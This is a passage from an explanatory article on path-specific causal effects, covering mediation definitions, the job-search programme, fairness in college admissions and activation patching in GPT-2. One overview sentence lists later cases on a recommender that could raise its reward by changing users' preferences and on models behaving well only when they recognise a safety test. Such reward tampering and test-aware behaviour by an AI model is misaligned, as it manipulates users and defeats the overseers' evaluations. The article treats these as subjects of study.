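# Path-specific causal effects in fairness, incentive analysis and interpretability

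## How an effect is divided among pathways

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect on an outcome that passes through chosen pathways. The concept comes from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics used to find the pathways by which a cause changes an outcome, once ordinary studies have established that it does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, traces the field to the path analysis that Wright developed in the 1920s. For decades afterwards, researchers divided effects mainly in linear models, where the pathways' contributions add up. The definitions that work in nonlinear models date from 1992 and 2001.

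Suppose an employer scores job applications with a program, and the same résumé gets different scores under two different names. The name then affects the score, and it could do so in at least two ways. The part of the program that computes the score may use the name directly. Or an earlier part may use the name to estimate some trait of the applicant, such as fluency in English, and the score may then depend on that estimate. Removing the fluency estimate would eliminate only the second effect.

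The route may matter in law too. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, originally from 2001) quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling on employment discrimination. According to the ruling, the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way toward an employee of another race if "everything else had been the same". This question concerns only the direct effect of race on the employer's decision. Race may also affect hiring through an applicant's qualifications, but the parties are not litigating that route.

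### Graphs, equations and counterfactuals

A causal graph has an arrow, or edge, from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The screener's graph has three variables: the name A, the fluency estimate M and the score Y. Edges run from A to M, from M to Y, and directly from A to Y. M is a mediator, a variable on a path from cause to outcome.

The graph shows what depends on what but not how. Structural equations fill that in. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value as a function of the variables with edges into it and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained:

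M = f_M(A, U_M)
Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y)

The background factors U are the rest of the résumé in the screener example, and everything that makes one patient respond differently from another in a medical trial.

To intervene on a variable, such as the name A, we replace its equation with a constant and recompute everything downstream. A counterfactual is the result of doing this to one particular unit with its background factors unchanged. Y(a) is the score that a given résumé would get if its name were set to a, whatever its actual name, and Y(a, m) is the score it would get if the fluency estimate were also set to m. Every effect below compares two values of the cause, a treatment a and a baseline a'.

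### Direct and indirect effects

The total effect is Y(a) − Y(a'). All the routes operate, and the difference lumps them together.

The controlled direct effect, Y(a, m) − Y(a', m), isolates the direct route by fixing the mediator M at the same value m in both terms. The effect can depend on the m we pick. In an example of Pearl's, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin alters how well the drug works. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug helps this patient only when aspirin is present. The drug then has a direct effect on the patient if aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, but none if it is fixed at zero.

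The pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), sets m to the value the mediator would have taken under a'. Its first term is a nested counterfactual, an outcome computed with one variable set as under a and another set as it would have been under a'. For the aspirin patient the effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment. A manufacturer who plans to reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches needs the average of this effect over patients who each keep their own aspirin habits.

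Indirect effects are harder to define. No variable sits on the edge from A to Y, so holding a variable fixed cannot block that edge, and there is no controlled indirect effect. Nested counterfactuals avoid this problem by leaving the cause at baseline and giving the mediator the value it would have taken under treatment. The resulting change in the outcome, Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), is the pure indirect effect. In the hiring case, with men as the baseline, Pearl interprets it as the change in men's hiring if men acquired the same qualifications as women. The pure direct effect is the change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them.

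One can also measure the indirect effect by applying the treatment in full, then returning only the mediator to its baseline value. The amount of the effect that disappears is the total indirect effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')).

The term "natural indirect effect" is used for two different quantities, which the older terms "pure indirect effect" and "total indirect effect" distinguish. The statisticians James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the pure direct and total indirect effects in 1992, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, and Pearl renamed the pure direct effect "natural". Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, but Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use it for the total indirect effect, as do several interpretability papers. Pearl (2014) objects that the second usage measures a change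 in a different direction from the total effect, which makes direct and indirect shares hard to compare.

### An example with two right answers

In a linear system none of this matters, since the pure and total versions coincide and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. A small nonlinear system shows what can go wrong. Let A be 0 for a name common among recent immigrants and 1 for a name common among the native-born. Let the fluency estimate simply copy it, and let the score contain a product:

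M = A
Y = A + M + 2AM

The name alone is worth one point, the fluency estimate alone is worth one point, and the two together bring two points more.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1) − Y(0) | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | 1 + 2m |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
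| Total indirect effect | Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Interaction | Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0) | 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 |

The pure direct and pure indirect effects sum to 2, which is half of the total effect. The other half is the interaction, which appears only when the mediator and the other route change together. The total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus this interaction.

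The share of the effect that went through M is 1/4 if measured by the pure indirect effect and 3/4 if measured by the total indirect effect. Both are correct. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) describes the choice as one of assigning the interaction to either the direct or the indirect effect, and calls it somewhat arbitrary in many contexts. One convention, the "percentage mediated" in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, a tutorial for clinical researchers, counts the interaction as mediated and would give 75% here.

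The choice is less arbitrary when the engineer has a particular repair in mind. If the engineer freezes the fluency estimate at its baseline value, the gap between the two names falls from 4 points to 1, so the total indirect effect of 3 is the right forecast of the improvement. If the engineer hides the name from the final scoring stage but leaves the fluency estimate alone, the remaining gap is the pure indirect effect of 1. Each repair on its own removes three quarters of the gap, so the two improvements can't be added to predict the effect of making both repairs, because their sum is 150% of the gap.

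Pearl's 2014 article gives an invented example in which the two answers differ even more in proportion. A training programme raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. The pass rate is 80% for students with both the programme and the homework, 40% with the programme alone, 30% with homework alone and 20% with neither. The programme raises the overall pass rate by 46 percentage points. If untrained students had the homework habits of trained ones, their pass rate would rise by 3.5 points, or 7% of the total effect. If the programme ran but homework stayed at its old level, the gain would shrink by 14 points, or 30.4%. The two figures differ because homework raises the pass rate by 10 points without the programme and by 40 points with it. Pearl calls the smaller figure the part of the effect that mediation explains, which the mediator is sufficient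 to produce, and the larger one the part owed to mediation, for which the mediator is necessary. The 7% is the relevant figure for a school that hopes to scrap the programme and only encourage homework.

### Choosing a path edge by edge

Most systems have more than one mediator, and the route of interest may be a single path through several of them. Pearl's 2001 paper defines the effect along such a route by marking the edges that belong to it. We then recompute each variable downstream of the cause in turn, using new values for inputs that arrive along marked edges and baseline values for the rest. The path-specific effect is the resulting value of Y minus Y(a').

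Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) point out in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that the earlier definitions are special cases of this rule. It yields the pure direct effect when only the edge from A to Y is marked, and the pure indirect effect when every edge except that one is marked. The rule also covers questions that neither effect can answer. In their example, AZT, an AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia, for which doctors prescribe antibiotics, and both drugs affect survival. Marking every edge except the one from antibiotics to survival gives the effect AZT would have on survival if the antibiotics acted as they would have without AZT.

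Here is the rule at work on a screener with two mediators. The program uses the name to compute a fluency estimate M₁. It then uses the name and the fluency estimate to compute a prediction M₂ of how long the applicant would stay in the job. The score depends on M₁ and M₂ and no longer on the name directly:

M₁ = A
M₂ = A + M₁
Y = M₁ + M₂ + M₁M₂

Changing A from 0 to 1 moves M₁ from 0 to 1, M₂ from 0 to 2, and Y from 0 to 5. How much of the change in Y is due to the path A → M₁ → M₂ → Y?

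The only edge into M₁ is on the route, so M₁ = 1. Two edges lead into M₂. The edge from M₁ is on the route and contributes 1, while the edge from A is off the route and contributes the baseline value 0, so M₂ = 1. Under full treatment, M₂ would be 2. The edge from M₂ to the score Y is on the route and contributes 1, but the edge from M₁ to Y is off the route, so M₁ counts as 0 there. Therefore Y = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and the path-specific effect is 1. Written as a nested counterfactual, this outcome is Y(M₁(a'), M₂(a', M₁(a))).

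M₁ had to be 1 as an input to M₂ and 0 as an input to Y. A variable that must take two different values in this way is called a recanting witness. When the units are people, it can make the effect impossible to measure with any experiment, as in the job-search case.

The two other routes, A → M₁ → Y and A → M₂ → Y, also have an effect of 1 each. The three routes together account for 3 of the 5 points. The remaining 2 come from the product M₁M₂ and belong to no single route.

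The number of ways to divide an effect grows quickly with the number of routes. Adding a direct edge from A to Y brings the number of routes to four. Daniel and colleagues count eight versions of the effect along each route, depending on which of the other routes are at baseline and which are at treatment. There are 4,096 ways to pick one version per route, and exactly 24 of them sum to the total effect. With a single mediator, only two combinations sum to the total effect, and the 1/4 and the 3/4 came from those two.

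### Running the counterfactual inside a network

A trained neural network is a set of structural equations. Its input serves as the background factors, and each internal activation, a number or list of numbers that one component passes to later ones, has an equation that computes it from earlier values. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe this correspondence for language models in *The Hydra Effect*, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a three-equation example, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), which is deterministic given the input X. To intervene, a researcher overwrites an activation and lets the rest of the computation run. Anyone with access to a network can run the same sentence through it under as many interventions as they like, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) emphasized this advantage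 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, when they brought mediation analysis to language models. A nested counterfactual such as Y(a, M(a')) can therefore be computed without assumptions about unobservable worlds. In activation patching, a researcher does this by running the network on a' and saving M, then running it on a with the saved M in place of the new one and reading the output.

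Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their outcome was the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" as the next word. This ratio was about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and about 13.1 after "The man said that". The change in the ratio is the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man". The team could then treat individual neurons as mediators and measure how much of this effect each one transmitted.

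*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with two prompts that differ only in the landmark they name: "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". Because both are English sentences about a landmark's location, patching between them identifies components that handle which landmark it is, but not those that handle the language or the sentence type. Here the Colosseum prompt is the treatment and the Louvre prompt is the baseline; interpretability researchers usually call them the clean and the corrupted prompt. Patching can go in either direction.

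- Denoising copies a treatment value into the baseline run. The Louvre prompt runs with one Colosseum activation inside it, and the shift toward "Rome" is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), the pure indirect effect.
- Noising copies a baseline value into the treatment run. The Colosseum prompt runs with one Louvre activation inside it, and the loss of "Rome" is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), the total indirect effect.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference between the two measurements is exactly the interaction. The paper uses "natural indirect effect" for the noising quantity. For the screener with Y = A + M + 2AM, denoising M gives 1 and noising it gives 3. In real language models, the gap can be large enough to change which components look important, as in the GPT-2 case below.

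Logic gates illustrate the difference. Suppose a behaviour appears only if components B and C are both in their treatment state, an AND gate. Denoising B alone does nothing, because C is still at baseline, while noising B alone removes the behaviour. The pure indirect effect through B is therefore zero, and the total indirect effect is the whole effect. If either component is enough, an OR gate, denoising B alone fully restores the behaviour, while noising B alone changes nothing, because C is still in its treatment state. If we score the behaviour as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the interaction is +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use this pair of gates, say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Pearl had earlier drawn the same distinction for mediation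 in the homework example.

Ordinary patching changes an activation for every later component at once, whereas path patching changes it along one edge at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the effect of an edge as the change in the output measure when a reference value replaces the activation on that edge alone. The recanting witness does not prevent this computation, because a programmer can give one value of M₁ to M₂ and a different one to the scoring stage. Longer paths need nested patches, in which the value patched into one run comes from a run that was itself patched. The theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows this. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that path patching can distinguish but that give the same results when whole components are patched. In one, a component influences the output only through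 a second component. In the other, the first component influences the output directly, while the second reacts to the first and boosts or dampens the signal.

### Four literatures and seven cases

Four groups of researchers use these definitions for different purposes. Statisticians and epidemiologists want to know how treatments work. They never see the same person both treated and untreated, so they spend much of their effort on identification, which means establishing whether data and stated assumptions determine an effect. Fairness researchers classify the paths from race or sex to a decision as permitted or forbidden. Researchers on agent incentives look for the variables that an optimal agent would have reason to manipulate, using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. Interpretability researchers look for the parts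 of a trained network that produce a behaviour.

The cases follow roughly that order. The first is a job-search programme for unemployed workers, the second is college admissions, and the third is a content recommender that could raise its reward by changing what its users like. The other four concern language models: the circuit that completes names in GPT-2, demographic bias in résumé screening, whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out, and whether its good behaviour in safety tests depends on recognising the test.

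## A job-search programme: what data can say about pathways

The Job Search Intervention Study, known as JOBS II, tested whether training unemployed people to look for work would also improve their mental health. The researchers randomly assigned 1,249 people to receive an invitation to workshops on job-search skills and 552 to receive a booklet of tips. Steen and Vansteelandt use the study as the running example in their chapter on mediation.

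The treatment A is the workshop, with the booklet as baseline. The outcome Y is depressive symptoms, and the mediator M is re-employment. A fourth variable, L, is self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own abilities. The workshop may raise confidence, confident people may find jobs more easily, and confidence may lift someone's mood whether or not they find a job. The graph therefore has four routes: A → Y, A → M → Y, A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y. The part of the benefit that came from jobs is the combined effect of the two routes through M.

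### What random assignment settles

The total effect is easy to estimate, because the average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). The two groups are random samples of the same population, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the total effect.

The split requires the average of Y(1, M(0)), the symptoms people would have after the workshop if their employment status were what it would have been after the booklet. No trial contains anyone in this condition. Researchers can observe M(1) but not M(0) for workshop participants, and for booklet recipients they can observe M(0) but not the symptoms those people would have had after the workshop.

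A further experiment that handed out jobs at random would not show how much of the workshop's effect runs through re-employment. Suppose that, in every 100 people, the workshop finds work for 20 who would otherwise have stayed unemployed and takes work from nobody, and that having a job after the workshop relieves depression in 50. The routes through re-employment relieve 20 people if all of the 20 are among the 50, and nobody if none of them are. The workshop experiment gives the 20 and the job experiment gives the 50, but neither gives the overlap. The total effect would reveal the overlap if re-employment were the only route, but the researchers can't assume that it is.

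Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, lists the conditions that make the split computable. They refer to a set C of measured background characteristics:

- Treatment and outcome have no common cause outside C.
- Treatment and mediator have no common cause outside C.
- Among people with the same treatment, mediator and outcome have no common cause outside C.
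- Among people with the same C, Y(1, m) is statistically independent of M(0). This is the cross-world assumption, so called because it relates one person's outcomes under two incompatible treatments.

Two technical conditions must also hold. A person's observed outcome must equal the counterfactual outcome for the treatment and mediator value they actually had, and every combination of treatment and mediator value must have some chance of occurring at each value of C.

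Random assignment guarantees the first two conditions on the list. For the third, the JOBS II researchers had to adjust for baseline depression, which predicts later depression and probably affects job prospects. They also recorded demographics, previous occupation and financial strain. Assigning jobs at random would guarantee the third condition, but it would also remove the workshop's influence on employment, which is half of what a mediation study is meant to measure.

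The cross-world assumption supplies the missing overlap. If people's employment prospects are unrelated to how a job would affect their mood, then half of the 20 benefit, and the routes through re-employment relieve 10 people in 100. The general calculation is known as the mediation formula:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, m, c] · P(m | A = 0, c) · P(c)

It averages the symptoms of workshop participants at each employment status, then weights each average by how common that status is among similar booklet recipients.

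Self-efficacy makes this calculation invalid. It affects both employment and mood, so leaving it out of C violates the third condition. But including it in C removes the route A → L → M → Y, which is part of the effect we want to estimate. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) describes such variables as common in epidemiology, especially when the mediator occurs long after the treatment.

### The recanting witness theorem

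Avin and colleagues proved that the trouble with variables like L remains even with the results of every possible experiment on a system. Whether a researcher can compute a path-specific effect from those results depends only on the graph. A variable R is a recanting witness if a selected path runs from the treatment through R to the outcome and another path from R to the outcome is not selected.

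The experiments determine the effect only if the graph contains no recanting witness. This condition is also sufficient when no background factor affects more than one variable. Steen and Vansteelandt describe how Ilya Shpitser later extended the result to systems with hidden common causes by applying the same test to groups of variables that such causes connect.

In Avin and colleagues' AZT example, pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so experiments cannot determine AZT's effect on survival when the edge from antibiotics to survival is left out. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so experiments can determine the effect that leaves out the edge from painkillers to survival.

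The proof constructs two models that agree on every experiment but disagree about the effect. A simpler pair shows why this is possible. Drop the edges A → M and A → Y from the job-search graph, and let the remaining variables take the values 0 and 1:

M = L
Y = 1 if L = M, and 0 otherwise

L = 1 stands for high confidence, M = 1 for having a job, and Y = 1 for good mood. People find work exactly when they are confident, and their mood is good exactly when they are both confident and employed or neither. Half the people are confident with or without the workshop. In world 1, the workshop changes nobody's confidence, so L(1) = L(0). In world 2, it reverses everybody's, so L(1) = 1 − L(0).

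| What the researcher sets | Result in world 1 | Result in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | L = 1 for half, M = L, Y = 1 for all | Same |
| L, with or without A | M = L, Y = 1 for all | Same |
| M, with or without A | L = 1 for half, Y = 1 for half | Same |
| L and M, with or without A | Y = 1 for all if L = M, otherwise for none | Same |

The effect along A → L → Y alone uses the treatment value L(1) on the edge from L to Y and the baseline value L(0) on the edge from L to M. So M = L(0), and Y = 1 exactly when L(1) = L(0). That holds for everyone in world 1 and for no one in world 2. At baseline Y is 1 in both worlds, so the effect is 0 in world 1 and −1 in world 2.

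The effect along A → L → M → Y is also 0 in world 1 and −1 in world 2, yet the total effect is 0 in both. In world 2, each route on its own would worsen everyone's mood, but an interaction of +2 cancels the two effects. A larger sample would not help distinguish the worlds. That would require rerunning the same subject under the other treatment, which is possible only for something like a neural network.

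The pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof is less extreme. In both models, the treatment lowers the share of people with R = 1 from two thirds to one third. In one, it changes R for everybody, raising it for some people and lowering it for others, while in the other it changes R for only a third of people.

The theorem concerns only what follows from the graph, so further assumptions about the equations can make an effect computable. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception. The equation for Y above is the same as Y = 1 − L − M + 2LM, and the product term is the obstacle because its value depends on how a person's L(1) and L(0) are related. Miles describes a result of Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele showing that the total indirect effect is computable if L and M do not interact, on average, in their effect on the outcome. This condition is easier to defend than a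 purely cross-world one because it can be tested against data.

Some other combinations of routes also avoid this problem, because they require only one value of L. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that researchers could estimate the effect of A → M → Y alone, or the combined effect of all routes through confidence or employment. But the first leaves out jobs that people found because the workshop made them confident, and the second includes mood gains that had nothing to do with jobs.

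### Four remedies and their costs

Any quantity that experiments can determine has the same value in both worlds, but the effect along A → L → Y differs between them, so experiments alone cannot determine it. Each remedy must therefore change the question, add an assumption or accept a range of answers.

**Interventional effects** replace a person's own M(0) with a random draw. Imagine that everyone attends the workshop and a lottery assigns each person an employment status. One lottery uses the odds of employment that similar people have after the workshop, and the other uses their odds after the booklet. The interventional indirect effect is the difference in average outcome between the two lotteries. It requires no cross-world independence, and researchers can compute it despite self-efficacy if they measure self-efficacy well. Measuring it well may be hard, and *Proximal Mediation Analysis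 with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) notes that existing methods break down if any part of the witness remains hidden.

The drawback is that an interventional effect can be non-zero even when there is no mediation in any individual. In a job-search version of Miles's counterexample, the workshop raises confidence for half the people. They find work only if they attend, and once confident they feel well with or without a job. The workshop lowers confidence for the other half. They find work either way, but after the workshop they feel well only if they have a job. Re-employment therefore doesn't transmit the workshop's effect on mood for anyone, because the people whose employment changes are not the people whose mood depends on employment.

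The lottery mixes these groups. Everyone draws a job under the workshop odds, but only half do under the booklet odds. Half of the people whose mood depends on a job therefore go without one, so the interventional effect is 1/4. In Miles's own version, who finds work is still partly due to chance, and the effect can be arbitrarily close to 1/4.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who helped develop interventional effects, expected such cases only in "extremely unusual settings". Miles replies that ruling them out is a further assumption, and that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even when the two groups overlap. The effect is still a sensible forecast for a policy that would shift a population's employment rate. Researchers on health disparities often want this kind of forecast, because they are looking for something to change and may not care whether it caused the disparity.

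The **recanting twins** method randomly draws the witness instead of the mediator. Iván Díaz proposed the idea in 2023, and *Recanting twins* (Vo, Williams and colleagues, 2024) developed it. Where L would have to take two values, one route receives the person's own L and the other receives a "twin", a random draw from the distribution of L among similar people. This fixes the problem shown by Miles's counterexample, because a route that has no effect on any individual has a twin effect of zero. The effects of the four routes, plus a fifth term meant to capture the confounding by L, also add up to the total effect.

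A twin effect of zero does not show that a route has no effect. In the two-worlds example, the twin is an independent coin toss, which matches the person's own L half the time under either treatment. The twin effect along A → L → Y is therefore 0 in both worlds, although the real effect in world 2 is −1 for every person. The fifth term is also 0. Vo and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to read twin effects as ordinary path-specific effects when a test finds no evidence that the fifth term differs from zero, but that reading would be wrong in world 2.

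Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, simulated 320 settings to see how often the two kinds of effect disagree. Depending on the scenario, the effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of settings and ranked the routes differently in 15% to 56%. The signs agree if a route affects everyone in the same direction. Ranking errors became more frequent as the correlation between L(0) and L(1) became more negative, and world 2 is the limiting case, with a correlation of −1. This correlation can't be determined from data, and the size of the fifth term did not predict the errors. The settings were not drawn from real applications, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an actual study would go wrong.

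**Separable effects** are the effects of parts of a treatment that someone could administer separately. Robins and Richardson introduced the idea in 2010, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) developed it into a theory of mediation that uses no nested counterfactuals and makes claims that future trials could test. Placebo-controlled drug trials already separate a treatment in this way. Taking a drug involves both swallowing a chemical and knowing that one may be receiving treatment. The placebo group gets the knowledge without the chemical, so comparing the groups isolates the effect that does not run through expectations. Patients can sometimes work out their group from side effects, which can spoil the comparison, so some trials use active placebos that imitate the side effects.

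This approach works only if a suitable split exists. Steen and Vansteelandt find it hard to imagine dividing the JOBS II workshop into one part that affects only re-employment and another that affects mood only by other routes. Self-efficacy (L) adds a further difficulty, because the routes A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y leave A along the same edge, so whatever part of the workshop raises confidence sets off both. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) finds that, with a variable like L in the graph, separable effects no longer reflect only mediation through M. One would have to split confidence as well, perhaps into the manner that impresses an employer and the private feeling that lifts one's mood. Vo and colleagues show that recanting-twin effects need no cross-world assumptions if both splits exist, but still need some if only the treatment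 can be split.

**Bounds** answer the original question with a range. If the workshop finds work for 20 people in 100 and a job helps 50 in 100, then between 0 and 20 in 100 are in both groups. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) describes such bounds for direct and indirect effects when treatment, mediator and outcome each have two values.

In the two-worlds example, the effect along A → L → Y is minus the share of people whose confidence the workshop changes. Two fair coins allow any share from 0 to 1, so the effect lies between −1 and 0, with the two worlds at the ends of the range. We learn only that the route doesn't help on average. The range narrows when the witness varies less. If 90% of people were confident without the workshop and 95% with it, the workshop would change the confidence of between 5% and 15% of people, and the effect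 would lie between −0.15 and −0.05.

### The dispute over cross-world quantities

Statisticians disagree about whether to use quantities like Y(1, M(0)). Steen and Vansteelandt describe a field split roughly into "skeptics" and "advocates" of the structural equation models that supply cross-world assumptions. In these models, if the background factors behind M are independent of those behind Y, then M(0) is independent of Y(1, m). A researcher who writes down the usual equations may therefore adopt this cross-world assumption without noticing.

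The sceptics object that no experiment could enforce this independence while leaving the mediator free to respond, and that no data could refute it. Robins and Richardson contrast these models with a weaker class that restricts only what happens under one set of compatible interventions, so every assumption is testable in principle. Some critics also question what Y(1, M(0)) would mean in practice. Producing it would require giving a workshop participant the employment status they would have had without the workshop, which nobody knows.

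Defenders reply that people who ask how a treatment works are asking about this. Miles accepts that the assumption is untestable, but argues that "M mediates the effect" is widely understood to mean that the treatment changed M, which then changed Y. If this happens to nobody, the total indirect effect is zero, but the interventional effect may not be. The question in the employment ruling quoted earlier has the same form. Vo and colleagues add that an intervention in a causal model is a mathematical operation that need not correspond to anything a person could do.

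The two-worlds example partly supports both sides. The worlds differ in whether the workshop changes anyone's confidence, so the question is meaningful. But an analyst who reports a single number for the effect along that route has chosen between the worlds without evidence. The sceptics' demand for a feasible intervention is useful even to someone who rejects their philosophy, because to explain how the treatment could be split into components, investigators have to say what the analysis is for.

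Before crediting or blaming re-employment for a given share of the workshop's effect on depression, a researcher has to be explicit about:

- whether the share includes the interaction between re-employment and the other routes;
- which measured characteristics account for every common cause of finding work and of mood;
- whether the workshop changes anything else that affects both, and if so, which further assumption or substitute effect deals with it;
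- why a person's employment prospects without the workshop should be unrelated, among similar people, to how a job would affect their mood with it.

Random assignment of the workshop settles none of these.

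## College admissions: which influences of race or sex count as unfair

Researchers who study discrimination can't assign race or sex at random, so they have even less experimental control than the JOBS II team, which randomly assigned its workshop. They also have to consider which of the ways race or sex can affect an application are unfair, and people disagree about that. This question didn't arise in JOBS II because no one objects to a workshop that improves people's mood by helping them find a job.

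The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants, yet each department admitted men and women at roughly equal rates. The gap arose because women applied more often to the most selective departments, so sex affected admission along the path sex → department → decision. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, say that this influence is not unfair. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the researchers who first analysed the figures were less comfortable with it, writing that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Both sides can accept the same graph and numbers but disagree about whether what happened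 before anyone applied can make the outcome unfair.

### Forbidding every path, or only some

The strictest answer is that no path may carry any influence. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a predictor as counterfactually fair if changing a person's race would leave the distribution of its predictions for that person unchanged. For a decision D, an applicant of race a' and another race a, the condition is:

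P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a') = P(D(a') = d | X = x, A = a')

X stands for everything else the college observes about the applicant. Both sides of the equation concern the same applicant, not two people with the same grades. To evaluate the left side, we must first infer the applicant's background factors from the record.

Deleting race from a program's inputs does not guarantee this kind of fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more. Aggressive drivers tend to like red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. A formula that uses car colour but not race overcharges that group. In a linear model, adding race to the formula removes the overcharge, because a red car can then count as weaker evidence of aggression when the driver belongs to the group.

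*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if sex shares no hidden cause with the other variables, a counterfactually fair process must admit men and women at equal overall rates. Under that assumption, Berkeley's unequal rates would violate counterfactual fairness. Anyone who thinks it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through choice of department needs a weaker condition.

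Path-specific fairness changes race only along a list Π of forbidden paths and leaves it as it was everywhere else:

E[D_Π(a) | W] = E[D | W]

W is the part of the applicant's record we choose to condition on. If Π contains every path and W is the whole record, this becomes counterfactual fairness.

### One applicant, three verdicts

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical college where race A affects an applicant's educational opportunities E, E affects the admissions test score T, and T affects the decision D. If the test is also biased, so that equally educated applicants of different races get different scores, the causal graph gains an edge directly from A to T.

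The college requires a score of 68 and rejects an applicant who scored 60. This applicant's education contributed all 60 points, and the test's bias added none. If the applicant had been of the other race, their education would have contributed 70 points and the test's bias would have added 5.

| Forbidden paths | Education | Test bias | Score | Decision | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → T → D | 60 | 5 | 65 | Reject | No unfairness |
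| A → E → T → D | 70 | 0 | 70 | Admit | Unfair |
| Both | 70 | 5 | 75 | Admit | Unfair |

All three calculations are correct. If the college is responsible only for its test, it has not wronged this applicant, since an unbiased test would have led to the same rejection. The college has wronged the applicant if it must also make up for unequal schooling. The equations determine what would have happened under each list of forbidden paths, but someone still has to choose the list. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as leaving that choice to institutions, which may well be the ones suspected of unfairness.

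Checking the paths one at a time can also miss an effect of race on admission. If admission required 72, the applicant would fail with 65 or 70 but pass with 75. An auditor who tested each path separately would find nothing wrong, although the college would have admitted the same applicant had they been of the other race. As in the AND gate example from the discussion of patching, the whole effect comes from the interaction between the paths.

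### Writing down the counterfactual

For larger graphs, Chiappa and Gillam use a recursive rule, which they credit to Ilya Shpitser. It starts at the decision and works back towards race. At each variable, we look at every incoming edge:

- If the edge is on no forbidden path, use the value its source takes when race is at baseline, a'.
- If the edge is on a forbidden path and comes from race itself, use the other race, a.
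- If the edge is on a forbidden path and comes from any other variable, move to that variable and repeat.

For the education path, the decision depends on the test score through a forbidden edge, so we move to the test score. The edge from race to the test score is permitted, so race takes the value a' there. The edge from education to the test score is forbidden, so we move to education. Its only input is race, along a forbidden edge, so race takes the value a there. The result is D(T(a', E(a))), which is the score of 70. For the test-bias path, the same steps give D(T(a, E(a'))), which is the score of 65.

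The graph that Nilforoshan and colleagues actually use has no edge from race to the test, but it has two features that the simplified version lacks. The college sees the applicant's race, and education also affects the score through a further variable M, the applicant's preparation for college. They suggest that a college might accept the influence of race through preparation but forbid A → E → T → D, which could reflect coaching for the test or its cultural bias. The rule then gives:

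D(a', T(E(a), M(E(a'))))

Education appears twice with different values, so it is a recanting witness. The moral distinction is easy to sympathise with, since coaching seems a worse reason to admit someone than preparation does, but experiments alone cannot determine the quantity it defines.

### Building a predictor that obeys the list

**Correcting the record** is Chiappa and Gillam's own method. The college chooses one group as the reference. For applicants outside that group, it recomputes the variables downstream of race as if race had the reference value along forbidden edges, but keeps each applicant's individual deviations from the average.

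In a linear model, this amounts to subtracting a constant. Suppose race affects schooling by p, schooling affects a test score by r, and schooling and the test score affect the predicted grade by q and s. Race also affects the test score directly, which the college permits, and the predicted grade directly by d. If the forbidden edges are those from race to schooling and from race to the grade, the forbidden effect is:

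d + p(q + rs)

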